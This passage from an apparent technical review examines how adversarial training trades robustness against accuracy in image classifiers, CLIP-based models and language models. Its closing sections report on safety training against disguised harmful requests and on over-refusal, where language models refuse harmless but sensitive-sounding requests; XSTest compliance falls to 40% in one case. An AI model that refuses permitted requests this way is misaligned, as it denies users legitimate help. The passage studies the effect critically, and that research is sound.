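Some perturbation budgets that raise accuracy are as large as those used for security. AdvProp uses budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and RobustBench also uses 4/255 for ImageNet. Earlier ImageNet attempts that lost accuracy used 16/255, so weaker attacks probably explain part of AdvProp's success.

A small perturbation budget alone doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. Hou and Liu's WideResNet lost 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 even with a budget of 1/255. When they gave ordinary images about twice as much weight in training their shared network, its standard accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, still 0.8 points below normal training.

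Virtual adversarial training can give the highest accuracy with perturbations far too large for a sensible defence. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues got their best validation accuracy with perturbations that left the images, in their words, "on the verge of total corruption".

Limits on the size of embedding perturbations have no equivalent in pixels. FreeLB limits the total length of the perturbation to between 0.15 and 0.6 on most tasks, while SMART lets each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001.

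None of these experiments shows that the resulting models are robust in the sense of AutoAttack:

- Miyato and colleagues found far fewer errors under their own kind of perturbation, but didn't try stronger attacks.
- Xie and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under attack at all. Their final network uses the main normalisation, which never processes attacked pictures during training. The auxiliary normalisation may be more robust, but with it B7 has 83.3% standard accuracy, 1.2 points less than ordinary training. AdvProp therefore doesn't confirm the same-task claim.
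- Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on a fixed collection of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. No attacker adapted to the model.

Zhu and colleagues ran a stronger test, with 2,000 attack steps, but only on embeddings. They measured how much the loss could rise around examples that all the compared models classified correctly. FreeLB had the smallest median increase on all three tasks.

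They argue that this stability goes with better accuracy, but their figures are mixed. On the paraphrase task, the ordinary model was the least stable but the most accurate, at 91.67% against 91.17% for FreeLB. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, a model trained with standard PGD attacks scored higher than the ordinary model, even though its loss rose about 20 times as much.

### Whether random noise or ordinary augmentation would do as well

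Any perturbation of the inputs can reduce overfitting, so a gain over ordinary training doesn't show that the perturbation had to be adversarial. The best evidence that adversarial choice matters comes from virtual adversarial training, which was more accurate than training with random perturbations. Random directions make the updates noisier, which might have explained the difference. Miyato and colleagues tested this on the digits by averaging nine random perturbations per update and retuning the weight of the penalty, but virtual adversarial training was still more accurate.

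*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that random noise has to be very large to change most networks' answers, although a tiny adversarial change that does so nearly always exists. If a prediction were sensitive to only one of 784 directions, the squared change caused by a random perturbation would average 1/784 of that caused by the worst perturbation of the same length.

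Better non-adversarial methods narrow the difference. One of them, Mean Teacher, trains the network to match predictions from a running average of its own earlier weights. In the equal-tuning comparison by Oliver and colleagues, it reached 94.35% accuracy on house numbers, compared with 94.37% for virtual adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 84.13% and provided about two thirds of the gain that virtual adversarial training did.

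AdvProp can be compared with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen changes such as rotation and shearing to training images. On EfficientNet-B0, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 0.5 points over basic training, and AdvProp raised it by 0.3. On the larger B7, AutoAugment again added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. In large networks, adversarial images therefore improve accuracy beyond what this kind of augmentation achieves alone.

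But Xie and colleagues never tried random noise with its own normalisation layers, so the adversarial perturbations may not account for all of the difference. Also giving AutoAugment's images separate normalisation raised B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%, which suggests that separate normalisation itself can help.

The case for choosing perturbations adversarially is weakest in language models. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3F, which keeps SMART's penalty for changed predictions but replaces the attack with random noise. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large on GLUE's development sets. SST-2 tests whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

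| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 68.0 | 96.4% |
| FreeLB | 90.6% | 71.1 | 96.7% |
| SMART | 91.1% | 70.6 | 96.9% |
| R3F, random noise | 91.1% | 71.2 | 97.0% |

Random noise matches the adversarial methods here and takes less computation. It needs about a third more than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas FreeLB and SMART need at least twice as much. The comparison slightly favours R3F, the random-noise method, because its scores are the best of ten runs and FreeLB's are medians of five. R3F's median on CoLA is 70.6, just below FreeLB's. On RTE, Aghajanyan and colleagues report 88.5% for a random-noise version, well below the 92.0% published for SMART, though the two papers may have used different training settings.

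Ordinary fine-tuning can also be improved without adversarial perturbations. Training for longer and correcting a known flaw in the optimiser raised the CoLA score from 68.0 to 69.4 and SST-2 accuracy from 96.4% to 96.9%.

SMART's own ablation gives a similar result for small datasets. With only the restriction on large updates and no adversarial penalty, BERT-base still reached 70.8% accuracy on RTE and kept 95% of the full gain. On MNLI, a larger dataset, removing the adversarial penalty eliminated nearly three quarters of the gain.

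Later work often adopted the simpler method. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) compares its technique with R3F but omits FreeLB and SMART, on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the embeddings while training LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions. The model's score on AlpacaEval, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. That score measures the judge's preferences rather than accuracy, but the gain did not require adversarial perturbations.

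Adversarial perturbations have also been useful outside images and text. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that two networks scored 0.47 and 0.49 on unaltered recordings after ordinary training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and substantially higher after adversarial training. Robust training therefore need not lower accuracy on that task, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the perturbations adversarially and how much came from perturbing the recordings at all.

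## Accuracy costs in vision-language and language models

Image classifiers lose less accuracy to robust training when they have more training data. Many current systems start from networks pretrained on far more images than the usual benchmarks contain, so they might lose less accuracy or none. A widely used example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes a picture's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify a picture without any labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest one.

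### Adversarial training during pretraining

Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, made CLIP robust after pretraining, by briefly training its image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attacked the pictures throughout pretraining instead. If u is the list for a picture, v₁ the list for its own caption and v₂, v₃ and so on those for the other captions in the batch, the main part of the loss is

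$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u,v_1)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau)}.$$

The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a temperature that the network learns. A second part of the loss compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. The attacker changes the picture, within the budget, to maximize this loss.

Suppose there are only two captions, τ is 0.05, and the picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the correct caption and 0.2 to the other. The network gives the correct caption a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If an attack swaps the two similarities, the probability falls to 12% and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked picture matches the correct caption better. The text encoder, which the researchers had pretrained normally, stays frozen.

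To save computation, Wang, Xie and colleagues began with small images and weak attacks. The network processed about 5.1 billion images at 112 × 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 × 224 and 128 million at 336 × 336. The number of attack steps rose from two to four, and the attack budget from 4/255 to 8/255 in the last stage. The table compares the resulting network, ΔCLIP, with OpenAI's CLIP at the same final resolution and with the more robust version of each earlier method. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

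| Test pictures | OpenAI CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% / 0% | 48.8% / 18.0% | 55.2% / 16.3% | 78.1% / 43.8% |
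| Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is far better than the earlier robust versions of CLIP, except on satellite pictures under attack. Testing on ImageNet alone would hide much of the accuracy that the earlier methods lose. A less robust version of TeCoA scores 80.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP at 224 × 224 pixels, probably because TeCoA learned from ImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-A, the difficult photographs used to test AdvProp, the same version scores 32.5% and OpenAI's CLIP scores 70.8%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that brief training on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to it.

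The comparison with ordinary CLIP is less clear. Across the 15 classification datasets that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, ΔCLIP's standard accuracy averages 2.2 points below that of OpenAI's network but 1.2 points above that of OpenCLIP, another CLIP network trained normally on a different set of 400 million captioned pictures. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP is 31.4 points below OpenAI's network but only 0.4 points below OpenCLIP, so most of the larger gap could come from the training data. On satellite pictures, ΔCLIP is about 24 points below both.

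Neither network is a fair reference for ΔCLIP, which has more than twice as many weights and was trained on a newer collection of about 1.4 billion images, with machine-written captions added to the originals. A normally trained network with those advantages might be more accurate than either reference. Wang, Xie and colleagues claim "little-to-no cost" in standard performance, but they didn't train such a network.

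### Robust training for questions about pictures

In LLaVA, an image encoder supplies visual features to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Instruction tuning trains the model on pictures, questions and correct answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues built one version with ΔCLIP as its encoder and ordinary instruction tuning. In two other versions, they also attacked the pictures during instruction tuning to make the model predict the wrong next word. The table shows scores on unaltered pictures.

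| Test | OpenAI CLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | ΔCLIP, attacked at 4/255 | ΔCLIP, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 76.6 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning (GQA) | 62.0 | 56.1 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| Reading text (TextVQA) | 46.1 | 27.1 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 85.9 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

With ordinary tuning, the ΔCLIP version loses at most one or two points on these tests. The ordinary model has the highest score in every row and also beats all three ΔCLIP versions on the three other tests in this comparison. In another set of results, where the ordinary model used OpenAI's lower-resolution encoder, ΔCLIP scores 74.8 on general questions against the ordinary model's 71.5. This lead disappears when both encoders use 336 × 336 pixels.

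The effect on accuracy of attacking the pictures during instruction tuning is easier to isolate, because all three ΔCLIP versions start from the same encoder. Tuning with an attack budget of 8/255 lowers the score on general questions from 75.9 to 69.4 on unaltered pictures and raises it from 41.1 to 52.4 under attacks of that size. The versions also differ slightly in which weights are updated, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference. The same tuning failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

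### Large models without adversarial training

Large-scale pretraining might also provide some robustness by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often altering a correctly classified ImageNet image caused the model to misclassify it. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

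The alterations were very different from those of AutoAttack. There were six groups:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks
- added objects from the COCO photographs
- common image damage, such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of objects, such as paintings

None of these image changes used a model's gradients, and their size had no fixed limit. OpenAI's CLIP shows that a model can resist such changes and still fail under worst-case attacks. Although it was trained on 400 million images, it got every answer wrong under attacks of size 4/255 on all 15 datasets used to test ΔCLIP.

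Larger models usually also have more training data, so the two averages partly measure the same thing. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they obtained

$$\text{attack success (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

For a model of constant size, tenfold more data lowers attack success by only 0.46 points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about 2 points, compared with 13.5 points under the simpler formula. Data quality may matter more than quantity. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't beat it.

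Most of these models had no adversarial training, so the study can't show whether scale reduces the accuracy lost to such training. It also compares published models that differ in architecture and training method. The CIFAR-10 scaling experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of data, because they varied the number of images within one adversarial training method.

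### A "zero-sacrifice" defence for existing encoders

Pretraining ΔCLIP took about a week on a large computing cluster, so most users can only adapt an existing encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes ZePAD, a way to do this without losing standard accuracy. ZePAD is designed to counter attackers who download a public encoder and use it to create alterations that also fool classifiers built on it.

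ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that the defender first trains on attacked pictures. The third is new, and the defender trains it only on unaltered pictures from the local dataset. All three then stay frozen while each gets its own small classifier. The system averages the three classifiers' predictions, with more weight for the more confident ones. If a classifier's highest class probability is m, its weight is proportional to

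$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}.$$

If the highest probabilities from ZePAD's three classifiers are 90%, 60% and 60%, the first classifier gets 65% of the total weight and the others 18% each. The third encoder is expected to be most confident on ordinary pictures and the other two on attacked ones. MixedNUTS relies on a similar difference in confidence. The weighting adds little in ZePAD. On CIFAR-10, a plain average gave 93.69% standard and 75.84% robust accuracy, compared with 93.56% and 77.74% for the weighted one.

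The next table gives average standard accuracy for public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. In the first comparison, the attacker knows one of the two public encoders, and the reference is a classifier built on that encoder alone. In the second, the attacker knows both, and the reference appears to combine them.

| New task | One public encoder | ZePAD | Two public encoders | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
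| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 94.81% | 92.87% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 82.63% | 82.51% | 85.70% | 85.05% |
| Animals | 88.52% | 98.14% | 91.82% | 96.83% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 94.51% | 84.09% | 94.75% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.09% | 73.41% | 68.38% | 67.91% |
| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | 73.47% | 94.47% |

The title's claim doesn't always hold. ZePAD's average accuracy is lower than the stronger reference's on three of the six tasks, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy is lower for all ten pairs of encoders. Even compared with a single encoder, ZePAD loses accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the eleven types of encoder, by up to 3.83 points, though the average doesn't show these losses.

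The large gains on other tasks probably have little to do with robust training. On house numbers, for example, the reference uses a frozen encoder trained on CIFAR-10, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on house numbers. A fair reference would include that encoder too, without any adversarial training.

Lei and colleagues made such a comparison for one encoder on the animal pictures. A single public encoder reached 85.01% standard accuracy, three encoders without adversarial training reached 90.84%, and full ZePAD reached 91.66%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding encoders, and adversarial training didn't reduce it. Without the third encoder, accuracy fell to 84.51%. The result supports the claim for this system and task if the robust accuracy of 74.71% is reliable.

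That robust accuracy comes from a fairly weak test. Even in what Lei and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker can access only the two public encoders, not the third encoder or the combined prediction. An attacker with access to the whole system could search for alterations that fool all three encoders together. MixedNUTS was tested against that kind of attack, so the two systems' results aren't comparable.

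### Changing only a few weights

A robust encoder might lose accuracy because adversarial training changes weights that have nothing to do with robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested a method that leaves most weights alone. They trained the network on attacked images for one pass over the data and recorded how strongly the adversarial loss depended on each weight. They then continued adversarial training on only the 5% of weights in the network's main layers that affected the loss most.

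The table shows results for ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. LoRA, a common alternative to full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Benchmark | Before adversarial training | All weights | LoRA | Selected weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% / 0% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
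| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% / 0% | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% / 0% | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

Training all the weights lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.2 points, about as much as Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost. Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet therefore didn't prevent this loss. The sparse method is nearly as robust as full training, but it lowers standard accuracy by another 1.5 to 4.4 points.

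This counts against the idea that needless changes to other weights cause the accuracy loss, since freezing those weights should then have prevented it. The selected weights also affect standard accuracy. Setting a similarly chosen 5% of the weights in the fully trained CIFAR-10 network to zero lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 43.60% to 3.70% and standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

With the TRADES objective, the sparse method reached 87.00% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 86.24% for full training, and was almost as robust. That is still more than nine points below the accuracy before adversarial training, and Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the trade-off. It takes as long as full training, so its main practical benefit is lower memory use.

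### Task scores and refusals in language models

Methods such as FreeLB perturb a language model's embeddings to raise its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Adversarial training for safety is instead meant to make a model refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them. The model may then do worse on ordinary tasks, such as exam questions, and refuse more harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second problem over-refusal and defines it as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign.

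*MixAT* (2025) measured both costs for several training methods. The training loss has three parts, which make harmful answers less likely, make safe answers more likely, and preserve the model's answers to ordinary requests. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the harmful requests. Some perturb the embeddings, some reword the text, and MixAT does both.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, MT-Bench scores conversations, and XSTest contains harmless requests that can sound dangerous. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one tested attack worked.

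| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests, any attack successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 56.2% | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 54.8% | 55.5 | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Reworded requests | 56.4% | 54.1 | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 54.3 | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with a further kind of altered text | 55.9% | 54.6 | 56.4% | 7.5% |

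Exam scores hardly change, while conversation scores fall by about six or seven points with every method. The number of harmless requests answered falls much more, except when training uses only reworded requests. In the last three rows, better protection comes with more refusals of harmless requests but almost no change in MMLU, so exam scores alone would not show the increase in refusals.

However, better protection doesn't always require refusing more harmless requests. MixAT answers more of them than training on perturbed embeddings alone, and it also protects much better. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only 40 harmful requests. The difference between 15.0% and 7.5% would then be three requests.

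Llama3-8B's performance fell more with MixAT. Its MMLU score dropped from 60.8% to 59.1%, its MT-Bench score from 73.3 to 55.6, and the share of XSTest requests it answered from 98.0% to 40.0%. Other methods can lower task scores more. One that perturbs a model's internal features lowered Zephyr's MMLU score to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the effects on newer models may differ.

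*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that defences against disguised requests often cause severe over-refusal. It attributes the problem to the models' internal features, which don't separate harmful requests well from similar harmless ones.

The connection is much weaker across finished models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). The models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't measure what adversarial training does to any one of them, but it suggests that a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests.

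### Why these costs differ from a loss of image accuracy

An image classifier's standard and robust accuracy are measured on the same labelled images, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. No such limit applies to a language model's task score, refusal rate and attack success rate, which are measured on three different sets of requests. A model that refuses everything resists every attack but is useless. The same problem can arise with LLaVA when an attacker tries to make it produce a particular sentence. At a budget of 4/255, these attacks always failed against the TeCoA version, but its descriptions of the attacked images scored only 65.2, compared with 121.1 for the ΔCLIP version with ordinary tuning.

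Refusals may also be easier to reverse than wrong answers. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Changing how the model chooses among them, without retraining it, cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged. By contrast, an image classifier that no longer recognises certain patterns usually needs further training to recover them.

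How much a refusal rate matters depends on what users ask. XSTest contains borderline requests on purpose, so Llama3-8B's drop in compliance from 98% to 40% doesn't mean it refuses most everyday requests. If one request in a hundred resembled those in XSTest, and the model handled all others as before, it would refuse about six more requests per thousand. Someone who often asks about medicines or computer security could be refused much more often.
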